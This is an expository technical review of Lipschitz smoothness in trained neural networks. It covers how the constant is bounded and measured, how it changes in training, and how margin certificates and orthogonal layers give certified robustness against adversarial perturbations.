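# Lipschitz smoothness of trained networks and its links to adversarial robustness, generalisation and transfer

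## What does it mean for a trained network to be smooth?

A trained neural network is Lipschitz smooth if nearby inputs always produce nearby outputs. Suppose the network is a teacher, meaning that a second network, the student, learns to reproduce its outputs. The teacher classifies images, and it receives two photographs of the same cat that differ only by faint grain. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a label from them. If the teacher is smooth, the two photographs have similar features. Researchers have argued that a smooth network is harder to fool, makes fewer mistakes on new data and provides better features for other networks. To assess these claims, we first need to quantify "nearby".

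### The Lipschitz constant

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The usual (Euclidean) distance between two such lists is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Say that the two cat photographs lie 0.5 apart and that their features lie 4 apart, so that the features moved 8 times as far as the image did. The Lipschitz constant of the network is the largest such ratio over all pairs of inputs. Equivalently, it is the smallest number L for which

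‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where f is the network and the double bars measure length. One pair of photographs with a ratio of 8 proves that L is at least 8. No finite collection of pairs proves that L is at most 8, since some untried pair may do worse.

The Lipschitz constant also depends on how one measures distance. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) allows one measure for the inputs and another for the outputs. The choice matters a good deal for images. If each of the 150,528 numbers in an image changes by 0.01, the largest single change is 0.01, but the Euclidean distance is about 3.9. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* that Euclidean distance also doesn't track what people see, since shifting a finely textured photograph by one pixel may move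 it a large Euclidean distance without changing how it looks.

L is a worst case over every possible input, and most possible inputs look nothing like photographs. It also doesn't show where a network is steep. The local Lipschitz constant is the same largest ratio taken only over a small region, usually a ball around one data point. Rosca and colleagues mapped local constants for small networks trained on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, by an exhaustive grid search inside each neighbourhood. They trained one network with a penalty on steep gradients around the training points, and another with spectral normalisation, which fixed the largest stretch of every layer at 1. The penalty lowered the local constants mainly near the data, whereas spectral normalisation flattened the function over much of the plane, including places with no data.

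For a differentiable network, L can also be described using the Jacobian. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input at a point x, and a very small step v from x changes the output by roughly J(x)v. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that triples lengths in one direction and halves them in the perpendicular direction has spectral norm 3. On a convex domain, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, L equals the largest spectral norm the Jacobian reaches (strictly, its least upper bound).

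The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves that a differentiable function f on a convex domain has Lipschitz constant L if and only if its Jacobian J(x) never stretches a vector by more than a factor of L. If f has Lipschitz constant L, a step of length t from x in a unit direction v moves the output by at most Lt. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives ‖J(x)v‖ ≤ L. Conversely, if the Jacobian never stretches a vector by more than a factor of L, each small step along the straight line from x to y moves the output by at most L times the step's length, so the total change is at most L‖x − y‖. This second argument needs convexity to keep the line inside the domain. On a horseshoe-shaped domain, the line between the two tips leaves the domain, and a function that changes slowly along the horseshoe can take very different values at tips that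 almost touch.

Many real networks use the ReLU function, which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and so has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. A Lipschitz function still has a derivative almost everywhere, and Luo and colleagues handle the kinks with a generalised gradient built from the ordinary gradients at neighbouring points. L may also be infinite. Self-attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind current language models, is generally not Lipschitz, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues note in *The Price of Robustness* (2026), so for these networks one has to restrict the inputs to a bounded set. Even when L is finite, computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, so practical work relies on bounds and estimates.

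### The other sense of "smooth"

Writers on optimisation use "smooth" for a different property. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, calls a function L-smooth in a sense equivalent to its gradient being L-Lipschitz. This means that the slope changes slowly, though the function itself may change quickly. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) calls this property "(Lipschitz) smooth", so the same name can refer to either property. Smoothness in this second sense matters for gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly moving its parameters against the gradient of the loss. If the gradient changes slowly, it remains a fair guide over a whole step, and any step size up to 1/L lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero.

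Neither property implies the other. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) uses x² as an example of an L-smooth function, since its slope, 2x, changes at the constant rate of 2. But the slope grows without limit, so x² has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line; its constant is 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and 20 on the interval from −10 to 10. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but is not L-smooth for any L, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The same is true of ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

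The two senses usually concern different variables as well. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) separates sensitivity to a model's inputs from optimisation, which concerns changes to its parameters. The claims about robustness, generalisation and transfer concern how fast the network's output changes as its input does. A network that is very easy to train can still end up very steep in its inputs.

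### From features to decisions

*Toward Student-Oriented Teacher Network Training For Knowledge Distillation* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2022) splits a classifier into a feature extractor and a classification head, and most work on teachers relies on a similar division. The extractor computes the features, which are the vector produced by a late layer before the head. The head turns the features into logits, one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label.

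Suppose the cat photograph gets a logit of 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "fox". Its output margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, here 3. A misclassified image has a negative output margin. The input margin is the distance from the photograph to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) describes the output margin as "wiggle room". L connects the two margins because it limits how fast the output margin can shrink as the image changes.

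An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice (Bungert, Raab and colleagues, 2021, *CLIP*). A correctly classified photograph with a tiny input margin therefore has an adversarial example close by. Adversarial training is the best-known response. At each training step, an algorithm searches within a small distance of each training image for a change that raises the loss, and the network learns from the changed image.

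The generalisation gap is a network's error on new data minus its error on the training data. A network that misclassifies none of its training images and 7% of new ones has a gap of 7 percentage points. Strictly, the error on new data is an average over the whole population the data come from. Researchers can't observe that average, so they estimate it with a held-out test set.

Distillation trains the student on the teacher's outputs or features. The outputs can carry more information than a label. For example, a teacher that gives "dog" a higher probability than "fox" for the cat photograph gives the student some information about which animals look alike. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes feature distillation, which in its simplest form penalises the squared distance between the student's feature vector and the teacher's. Transfer learning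 instead reuses the trained network itself as the starting point for another task, often by keeping its feature extractor and fitting a new head, with or without further training of the rest.

### Why L means little on its own

Multiplying the weights and offsets of the cat classifier's last layer by 10 changes the logits for this image to 70, 40 and 10. The order of the logits stays the same for every image, so the network makes the same decisions as before. But any change in the input now moves the logits ten times as far, so a Lipschitz constant of 5 becomes 50. The same perturbations fool both classifiers, so it would be wrong to conclude from the larger constant that the second is ten times less stable.

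The remedy is to compare L with the output margin, which has grown from 3 to 30. The ratio of margin to L is 0.6 in both cases. Von Berg and colleagues also object to using L alone, because one can rescale the scores without changing any prediction, so L need not reflect the geometry of the boundary between the classes. They therefore divide the margin by L.

The rescaling does change the probabilities. The classifier gives "cat" about 95% with the original logits and practically 100% with the enlarged ones. This matters somewhat for distillation, where the student may copy the probabilities. It also makes the scale of the logits unlikely to stay fixed during training, because cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the class scores for correctly classified images spread further apart.

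An experiment by Rosca and colleagues shows how output scale can complicate comparisons of smoothness. They trained two classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with different learning rates, and found that an upper bound on L differed between them throughout training at the same test accuracy. They interpreted this as a difference in smoothness. It may well be one, but they did not divide the bound by any margin, so some of the difference could come from scale alone.

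Dividing the score by L corrects for uniform rescaling but little else. Suppose a classifier labels numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a score. If the score is x, then at x = 0.5 the score is 0.5, L is 1 and the ratio is 0.5, which equals the input margin, the distance to the boundary at zero. If the score is x³, every label stays the same, but the score at 0.5 is 0.125 and L is 3, so the ratio drops to about 0.04 even though the input margin is still 0.5. von Berg and colleagues point out this dependence on the choice of score function. A low ratio may thus be due to the score function even when the classifier is stable.

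Features have the same problem, in a slightly worse form. Multiplying all the features by 10 and dividing the weights applied to them by 10 leaves the logits unchanged but raises the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor tenfold. A change in the features should therefore be compared with their spread, for instance the typical distance between the features of two unrelated photographs. The cat's movement of 4 is modest if that distance is 40, but if it is 5, the faint grain has moved the cat's features by most of the typical distance between unrelated photographs.

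The constant also depends on the units of the input. A network that reads pixel values from 0 to 255 has a constant 255 times smaller than the same network with inputs rescaled to between 0 and 1. On the two-moons data, Rosca and colleagues found that a network held to a constant of 1 fitted the points badly. The fit was much better when they either raised the limit to 10 or kept it at 1 and rescaled the data. Calling one network smoother than another should therefore mean that its L is smaller relative to the scale of its outputs, with both networks' inputs in the same units.

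### The constant function

As Rosca and colleagues write, "a constant function is very smooth, but not very useful." For example, a classifier that answers "cat" to every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, and no perturbation ever changes its label. On a task with ten equally common classes, it errs on 90% of the training data and 90% of new data, so its generalisation gap is zero. It is perfect by three of the measures that people use to argue for smoothness, yet it has learned nothing. The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant doesn't reveal the problem either, since it is infinite on actual cats. All of these measures need to be considered alongside accuracy.

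A working classifier must change its output somewhere, and how quickly depends partly on the data. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) observes that if two training points of different classes lie very close together, any classifier that gets both right must have a large Lipschitz constant L. If the points are 0.1 apart and their scores must differ by 1, L must be at least 10.

Rosca mentions a stricter safeguard, the bi-Lipschitz condition, which also requires the distance between two outputs to be at least some fixed positive multiple of the distance between their inputs. This excludes the constant function, but it is too strict for an image classifier. No continuous map from 150,528 pixel values to, say, 512 features can keep all distinct images apart, nor should it, because good features ignore the grain in the cat photograph. The lower bound can apply at most to selected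 pairs, such as images of different classes, and selecting them already requires some knowledge of the task.

### Three claims

The case for smooth networks rests on three claims, which need separate tests. The robustness claim is that a network whose L is small relative to its output margins leaves less room for adversarial examples near its inputs. The generalisation claim, which Rosca and colleagues make for overparameterised networks (those with many more parameters than they need to fit the training data), is that the smoother of two such networks makes fewer errors on new data. The transfer claim is that smoother networks pass on more useful features, either to a student network or to a new task. Dong and colleagues argue that a smoother teacher produces a more accurate student, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that the student can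 also inherit its teacher's robustness with the right set-up.

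## How smooth are trained networks, and how can it be measured?

Nobody can compute the Lipschitz constant L exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers calculate an upper bound from the weights and a lower bound from the slopes at actual data points. For a large image classifier, the two bounds can differ by a factor of about 10^40, so a claim about smoothness depends heavily on which one it uses.

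### Why the exact constant is out of reach

For a given input, each neuron in a ReLU network is either on, and passes its value through unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. If we know which neurons are on, the Jacobian is a plain product of matrices:

J(x) = W_ℓ D_ℓ(x) W_(ℓ−1) D_(ℓ−1)(x) … D_1(x) W_0.

The W's are the layers' weight matrices. Each D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. Only the D's depend on x, so L is the largest spectral norm of this product over all the on/off patterns that some input produces.

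Pintore and Després (2024) point out in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the computation needed to check every pattern of active and inactive neurons grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A network with only 100 neurons has 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30. The resulting Lipschitz estimate may also be too high, because some patterns don't occur for any input.

Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing L exactly is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network would also solve a large family of difficult problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Exact algorithms do exist, but their running time can grow exponentially, which limits them to small networks.

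### An upper bound from the weights

Follow two inputs x and y through the network. The first layer multiplies each by W_0 and adds the same offset to both. The offset cancels when we subtract, so the distance between the two grows by at most the spectral norm ‖W_0‖. ReLU can't increase the distance, since max(0, a) and max(0, b) are never further apart than a and b. The same argument applies to every later layer, which gives

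L ≤ ‖W_ℓ‖ · ‖W_(ℓ−1)‖ · … · ‖W_0‖.

Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. This general rule underlies the bound on a network's Lipschitz constant given by the product of its layers' spectral norms, which are quick to compute even for very large networks. The same product also appears in several bounds on the generalisation gap.

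The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than L. The two are equal only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer is diag(3, 0.1), which triples the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the second layer is diag(0.1, 3), which does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 3, so the product is 9. But together they multiply both coordinates by 0.3, so the true constant is 0.3, and a ReLU between the layers changes neither number. The error compounds with depth. Ten such pairs in a row have a product of about 3.5 billion and a true constant of about 0.000006.

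Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, describe several other ways that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can overestimate the network's true constant. If one layer computes y = ReLU(1000x) and the next computes ReLU(−1000y), the product is a million. But y is never negative, so the second layer always outputs 0 and the true constant is 0.

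The product also does not depend on the offsets. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b) is 0 everywhere when b is 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. When b is 1, the function has slope 1 between 0 and 1, so the constant is 1. The product is 2 in both cases. Kuang and colleagues prove that in a layer of d neurons, changing the offsets alone can move the true constant from 0 to an amount proportional to d.

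A third cause is the same rescaling that made L hard to interpret for features. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and offset by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, the network computes the same function, but its product bound may be hundreds of times larger.

Tighter bounds remove part of this excess. For a small three-layer network trained on MNIST, Kuang and colleagues obtained a product of 26.78. Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices that here uses the fact that ReLU never decreases, lowered the bound to 17.88 in almost five minutes. Choosing a better scale for each neuron was enough to lower it from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, so more than half of the improvement came from undoing arbitrary scaling.

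Pintore and Després analyse a different improvement by Combettes and Pesquet, which multiplies some neighbouring weight matrices together before taking norms. In the diagonal example, it averages 9 and 0.3, giving 4.65. However, the number of terms in this average doubles with each additional hidden layer.

None of this makes the bound tight for a large network. Virmaux and Scaman reduced the product by a factor of up to 8 with their own refinement, but their bounds for AlexNet, an early image classifier, stayed extremely large. They left open whether the true Lipschitz constant was near those bounds.

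### A lower bound from the data

L is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over all inputs, so the norm at any single input is a lower bound on L. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compute this norm at every training point and keep the largest value. They also compared pairs of training points directly, as in the definition of L, but this gave a weaker lower bound. Late in the training of one small network, the highest ratio of output distance to input distance for any pair was 8.8, while the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4. This is expected because the ratio for two distant points averages the slope along the line between them.

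The lower bound takes a lot of computation for large networks. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and each photograph needs a Jacobian of 1,000 by 150,528 numbers. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing all these Jacobians once takes almost as much computation as an entire training run, so they used 200,000 photographs for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier. A check on the smaller ResNet18 suggests that using this smaller sample makes the estimate about 10% too low on average, which is a minor error here.

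The upper bound for ResNet50 was about 10^27 before training, and the gap between the two bounds reached roughly 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is the informative one. They compare it with an "effective" constant, the largest Jacobian norm in and around the region where data occur. They don't claim that the lower bound is close to L over all possible inputs.

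They tested this almost directly in two dimensions. They drew 45 points from three overlapping clusters in a square, trained a network with two hidden layers until it classified all 45 correctly, and measured the Jacobian norm at a million points across the square. The largest was 144.2. The lower bound from the 45 training points was 135.8, about 6% less, and the product bound was 389.1. The function was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay close to those boundaries because the clusters overlapped.

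This is good evidence for the plane, but the same method can't work for photographs. A million points cover a square at intervals of 0.01, but in 150,528 dimensions, even two values per coordinate would require 2^150,528 points. Khromov and Singh therefore looked for steeper places in several ways that needed less computation. They took the 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the largest Jacobian norms for ResNet18 and averaged them in pairs. The norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of 2. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they moved each image in the direction that raised the loss. The lower bound rose slightly for some networks (from 172.2 to 173.1 in one) and fell slightly for others (from 756.4 to 739.0 in one).

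These checks make it less likely that the Jacobian norm is far larger near the training points than at them, but they aren't very demanding. Averaged images are only another sample, and an attack that raises the loss doesn't necessarily reach points where the Jacobian norm is larger. A harder test would run gradient ascent on the Jacobian norm from each image. Luo and colleagues use a similar search to check the constants of activation functions such as ReLU.

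Even a perfect search would only raise a lower bound, which can't certify that a classifier resists perturbations of a given size. Proving that network A is smoother than network B would require A's upper bound to lie below B's lower bound, which is hopeless when a network's upper and lower bounds are 40 orders of magnitude apart. Comparisons based on lower bounds assume that the bound underestimates the true Lipschitz constant by a similar factor in each network. This seems plausible to me for similar networks trained on the same data, and less so for very different architectures.

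### How the constant changes during training

Training starts from random weights, and a random network is much smoother than its product bound suggests. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied very wide networks without offsets under a standard random initialisation. They proved that, with high probability and up to a constant factor, L grows with the number of hidden layers ℓ only as the square root of 1 + ln ℓ. Going from 1 hidden layer to 50 multiplies this expression by about 2.2. Under the same initialisation, each square weight matrix in a wide network has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so the product bound for 50 of them is more than 10^22 before training begins.

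Training makes the network steeper. Khromov and Singh trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST1D, a dataset in which each digit is a list of 40 numbers. Between initialisation and convergence, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold at a width of 256 neurons. At a width of 65,536, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound only 10-fold. Even the wider network had moved far from its initial smoothness, although some theories of very wide networks treat them as staying close to their initial state.

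The growth slowed but did not stop. Late in training, the lower bound rose roughly as the 0.46th power of the number of epochs (passes through the training data) in the narrower network, and as the 0.49th power in ResNet50. The upper bound for ResNet50 rose as the 7.3rd power. Between epochs 60 and 90, these fitted rates correspond to a rise of about 22% in ResNet50's lower bound and a 19-fold rise in its upper bound.

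Khromov and Singh also derive a limit on the growth. If every gradient has length at most B and the learning rate is at most η, T steps move the parameters by at most ηBT, which limits how much steeper the function can become. This limit rises in proportion to T, whereas the observed growth was closer to the square root of T. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) models the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant as a random process driven by noisy gradients, and includes a proposition on unbounded growth near convergence.

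Part of this growth is probably a change of scale, since cross-entropy can be lowered by enlarging the outputs and Khromov and Singh didn't divide their bounds by the output margin. They found that applying softmax, which confines the outputs to between 0 and 1, greatly reduced the constant. But the bounds also grew under squared-error loss, which has fixed targets and so can't be lowered by enlarging the outputs indefinitely. Some growth is unavoidable, since an untrained network is nearly flat and has to become steeper to separate the classes.

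The training method also affects the bounds. They were much higher with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and Adam also moved the parameters further. Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, lowered the bounds. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also lowered them.

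### Width and label noise

Larger networks are not always steeper, even though they can represent more complicated functions. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of 16 different widths on CIFAR-100, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs, which they grouped into 20 broad classes. Both bounds and the average Jacobian norm rose with width up to a point and then fell. All three peaked near the interpolation threshold, where a network has just about enough parameters to fit all the training data. Khromov and Singh estimate that this threshold lies between widths 11 and 12, where the number of parameters matches the number of training images. The test loss followed a similar curve, a pattern known as double descent.

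The effect is clearest in one set of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant was 148 at width 5, 634 at width 7 and 756 at width 10, then fell to 172 at width 20 and 106 at width 40. A natural explanation is that a network at the threshold has few ways to fit every point, so its output may have to change sharply between them. Training a wider network, which can fit the same points in many ways, tends to produce a smoother fit. The law of robustness, a theorem about models that fit their training data exactly, also links smoothness to having many more parameters than data points.

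Differences in output scale could again distort the comparison, but the rise and fall also appeared under squared-error loss. The upper bound was less consistent, and for fully connected networks on MNIST1D it started to rise again at large widths.

Khromov and Singh then shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels, in steps of 10%, and trained networks of 15 widths on each version. They expected label noise to make a network steeper only while the network could still memorise the shuffled labels. To see why, suppose the labels are +1 and −1 at random and the network is too small to memorise them. Under squared error, its best option is to output 0 everywhere, and that function has a Lipschitz constant of 0.

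The results agreed with this. At a fixed width, the lower bound rose and then fell as the share of shuffled labels increased. At a fixed share of shuffled labels, it rose and then fell as width increased, and shuffling more labels moved the peak towards larger networks. Heavily overparameterised networks also fitted random labels more smoothly than smaller ones did. A low Lipschitz constant can therefore mean that a network has fitted its data smoothly or that it has failed to fit them.

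### Why attention has no global constant

The product bound gives no finite value for transformers. A transformer represents a text or image as a sequence of vectors called tokens, and self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average over the sequence. The standard version computes the weights by applying softmax to dot products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the tokens can be arbitrarily large.

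For example, suppose the tokens are the numbers 0, R and −R, and the weights for the first token come from its products with all three. These products are all 0, so each token gets a weight of one third and the average is 0. If the first token increases slightly, its product with R rises and its product with −R falls. Weight therefore moves from −R to R, and the average moves by an amount that depends on the distance between them. The slope is (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. The slope has no upper limit because R can be arbitrarily large.

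Kim and colleagues propose a Lipschitz version of self-attention, in which the weights depend on the distance between tokens. Tokens at R and −R then have almost no influence on a token at 0 when R is large.

*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that, for tokens of limited size, the local Lipschitz constant of standard attention is at most C√n, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the weights and the maximum token size. On real text in two language models, BERT and GPT-2, the measured constant grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of n. Making a text 16 times as long therefore about doubles the constant, while the bound allows it to quadruple. Worst-case inputs did reach the √n rate, so the bound can't be improved in general. These results cover a single attention layer, and multiplying the constants of every layer in a transformer would again give a loose product bound.

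### Training under an enforced bound

Another approach is to limit the Lipschitz constant during training, so that the finished network has a guaranteed upper bound. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) does this for transformers by constraining the weights throughout training. A small model with a bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy on Shakespeare's text. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline's accuracy required a bound of 10^264.

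That number is an upper bound, and the true constant may be smaller by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so it doesn't show that an accurate language model has to be steep. The experiment does show that, at this scale, getting a guarantee with these methods meant losing almost half of the baseline's accuracy. The trade-off also depends on the optimiser. Switching from AdamW, a common variant of Adam, to a newer optimiser called Muon gave the same performance with a smaller upper bound.

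The product may be loose partly because networks are trained without constraining it. Kuang and colleagues constrained it directly and replaced ReLU with paired sine and cosine functions, which avoid dead neurons and make separate offsets unnecessary. For most of the limits they tested on classification, their networks reached a lower cross-entropy than networks built with more sophisticated bounds.

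## Why does a small Lipschitz constant limit adversarial examples?

A classifier changes its label only when another class's logit overtakes the winning one. The Lipschitz constant L limits how much the logits can change for a given change in the input, so each input with a positive output margin has a region around it that contains no adversarial examples. This region is larger when L is smaller relative to the margin. Its guaranteed size is called the certified radius, which we can compute with a single run of the network once we have an upper bound on L.

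### The margin certificate

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation of length r to the cat photograph. By the definition of L, the vector of logits moves by at most Lr. Let the logit for "cat" fall by a and the logit for "dog" rise by b. Both changes are part of the same movement, so a² + b² ≤ (Lr)². The gap between the two classes shrinks by a + b, which is largest when a and b are equal. Each is then Lr/√2, and their sum is √2·Lr. The same limit applies to every other class, so the label can't change as long as

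r < margin / (√2·L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) contains a full proof. For a margin of 2, the certified radius is 1.41 if L is 1 and 0.14 if L is 10. The cat classifier from earlier, with a margin of 3 and a constant of 5, has a radius of 0.42, and rescaling its logits doesn't change that radius.

A large margin guarantees very little robustness unless L is also small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

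The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which the two logits move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Tsuzuku and colleagues also prove a version that uses the weights of the last layer. In that layer, the gap between "cat" and "dog" depends only on the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, so they multiply the Lipschitz constant of the rest of the network by the length of that difference. A two-class classifier can use the sign of a single score as its label. The √2 then disappears, and the radius is the absolute value of the score divided by L.

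The certificate guarantees that the network's label is stable around an image, whether or not that label is correct. If the network confidently labels a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will give every nearby image the same wrong label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's label is both correct and certified to a given radius. They compare it with clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that the network labels correctly.

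A small certified radius does not prove that an adversarial example is nearby, because the network may be much less steep around this image than L allows, or the bound on L may be far too high.

### Why ordinary training gives tiny radii

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much a loose bound matters. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, equivalent to changing about nine pixel values by one level each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The median adversarial perturbation they could find had length 0.97, about 80 times the certified radius.

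Most of this discrepancy came from the upper bound on L, which was about 40 times the steepest slope found anywhere. Using the slope near each image would have increased the radius by only another factor of 1.13. Attacks succeeded at about 1.8 times the radius based on local slopes, which accounts for the rest. These figures are estimates because the steepest slope found may not be the steepest there is.

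One can also tighten the bound around each input. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) uses the fact that many ReLU neurons have inputs so far below zero that a small perturbation can't switch them on. Leaving those neurons out gives smaller weight matrices with smaller spectral norms. In typical settings this improved on the global constant by a factor of 2 to 3, which is useful but much less than 40.

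Training for a large radius helps far more. Lipschitz-margin training, introduced by Tsuzuku and colleagues, adds √2·c·L to every logit except the correct one before computing the loss, where c is the target radius. In the cat photograph example, the logits are 7, 4 and 1, and L = 5. If c is 0.5, the addition is 3.54, and the logits become 7, 7.54 and 4.54. "Dog" now has the highest score, so the loss treats a correct prediction as a mistake. Training can fix this by widening the margin or lowering L.

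With this method, the median certified radius of the same small network rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation that fooled the ordinary network. Accounting for the bound during training also made it much tighter, and the adversarial perturbations found were only 1.72 times as long as the certified radius at the median. At extremely high values of c, however, a constant function becomes the best solution.

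### How the choice of norm changes the radius

So far, L and r use Euclidean distance. Another common measure is the max norm, the largest change to any single number in the image. If we measure both the inputs and the logits this way, each logit can change by up to Lr, so the gap between two classes can shrink by up to 2Lr and the radius is margin/(2L). If we instead measure both by adding up the absolute changes, the changes to the two logits can total at most Lr, so the gap can shrink by at most Lr and the radius is margin/L. Brau and colleagues give a single formula for all these cases.

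The value of L also changes, and this usually matters more than the factor in front of it. For example, a score that adds up all 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image and divides by 28 has a Euclidean constant of 1. But raising every pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.28, so its max-norm constant is 28.

The same factor of √d appears when we convert a certificate from the Euclidean norm to the max norm. Changing each of d numbers by t gives a Euclidean distance of t√d, so a Euclidean radius of r guarantees a max-norm radius of only r/√d. Tsuzuku and colleagues' median radius of 1.02 becomes 0.036. They acknowledge that this is worse than an earlier result by Kolter and Wong, who used the same network and certified more than 94% of examples against max-norm changes of up to 0.1, though with much more computation. In the other direction, a max-norm radius of 0.1 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only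 0.1, about a tenth of 1.02, so each method does better in the norm it was designed for.

For a photograph of 150,528 numbers, √d is 388, so a Euclidean radius of 1 includes changes of about two thirds of one level out of 255 to every number, which nobody would notice. The same radius includes changing any single number from 0 to its maximum. A Euclidean certificate is therefore much stronger against changes concentrated in a few numbers than against changes spread over the whole image.

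### Building networks with a constant of 1

Lipschitz-margin training estimates L at each step and reduces it. A more direct approach is to give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product bound for the whole network is then also at most 1 at any depth, so certification depends only on the margin.

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm gives each linear layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it can leave layers that shrink most differences between inputs. If a matrix scales one direction by 1 and every other direction by 0.1, several such layers may leave little margin. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths, so differences between images survive every layer. They also make the product bound tight, because they scale all directions equally and no direction of greatest stretch has to line up with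 the next layer's. Luo and colleagues prove that a layer with fewer outputs than inputs can still have a constant of 1 in this way, though it must erase some directions completely.

In 2017, Cisse and colleagues used Parseval networks to push weight matrices towards orthogonality. A matrix W is orthogonal when WᵀW is the identity matrix I, so they added a penalty on the squared entries of WᵀW − I to the training loss. Training balances this penalty against the rest of the loss, so the weights end up close to orthogonal, but without a strict guarantee.

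Limiting the weights through Parseval training did not make a network more robust than plain weight decay did in a test by Tsuzuku and colleagues on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They attacked four versions of a 16-layer network with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5. The Parseval network kept 17.9% accuracy, and the network with weight decay kept 21.0%. Lipschitz-margin training, their own method, kept 55.1%, though its clean accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% for the other two. They attribute the difference in robustness to their method enlarging the margin and accounting for batch normalisation, a rescaling step between layers that can undo the limits on the weights. The attack made 100 steps from a single starting point, so a stronger one might have lowered all the accuracies under attack.

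Later methods make the weights orthogonal by construction. One of them trains an unrestricted matrix θ and uses the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal, as the layer's weights. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number, and its exponential is a rotation with that number as the angle. Gradient descent can change the angle freely, and the layer still preserves lengths. The Cayley transform also produces an orthogonal matrix from θ − θᵀ, but uses a matrix inverse instead of the exponential.

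In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead start from orthogonal weight matrices and multiply each by a small rotation at every training step. This needs less computation, so they could train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. They approximate each rotation with a few terms of a series, and once per epoch they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

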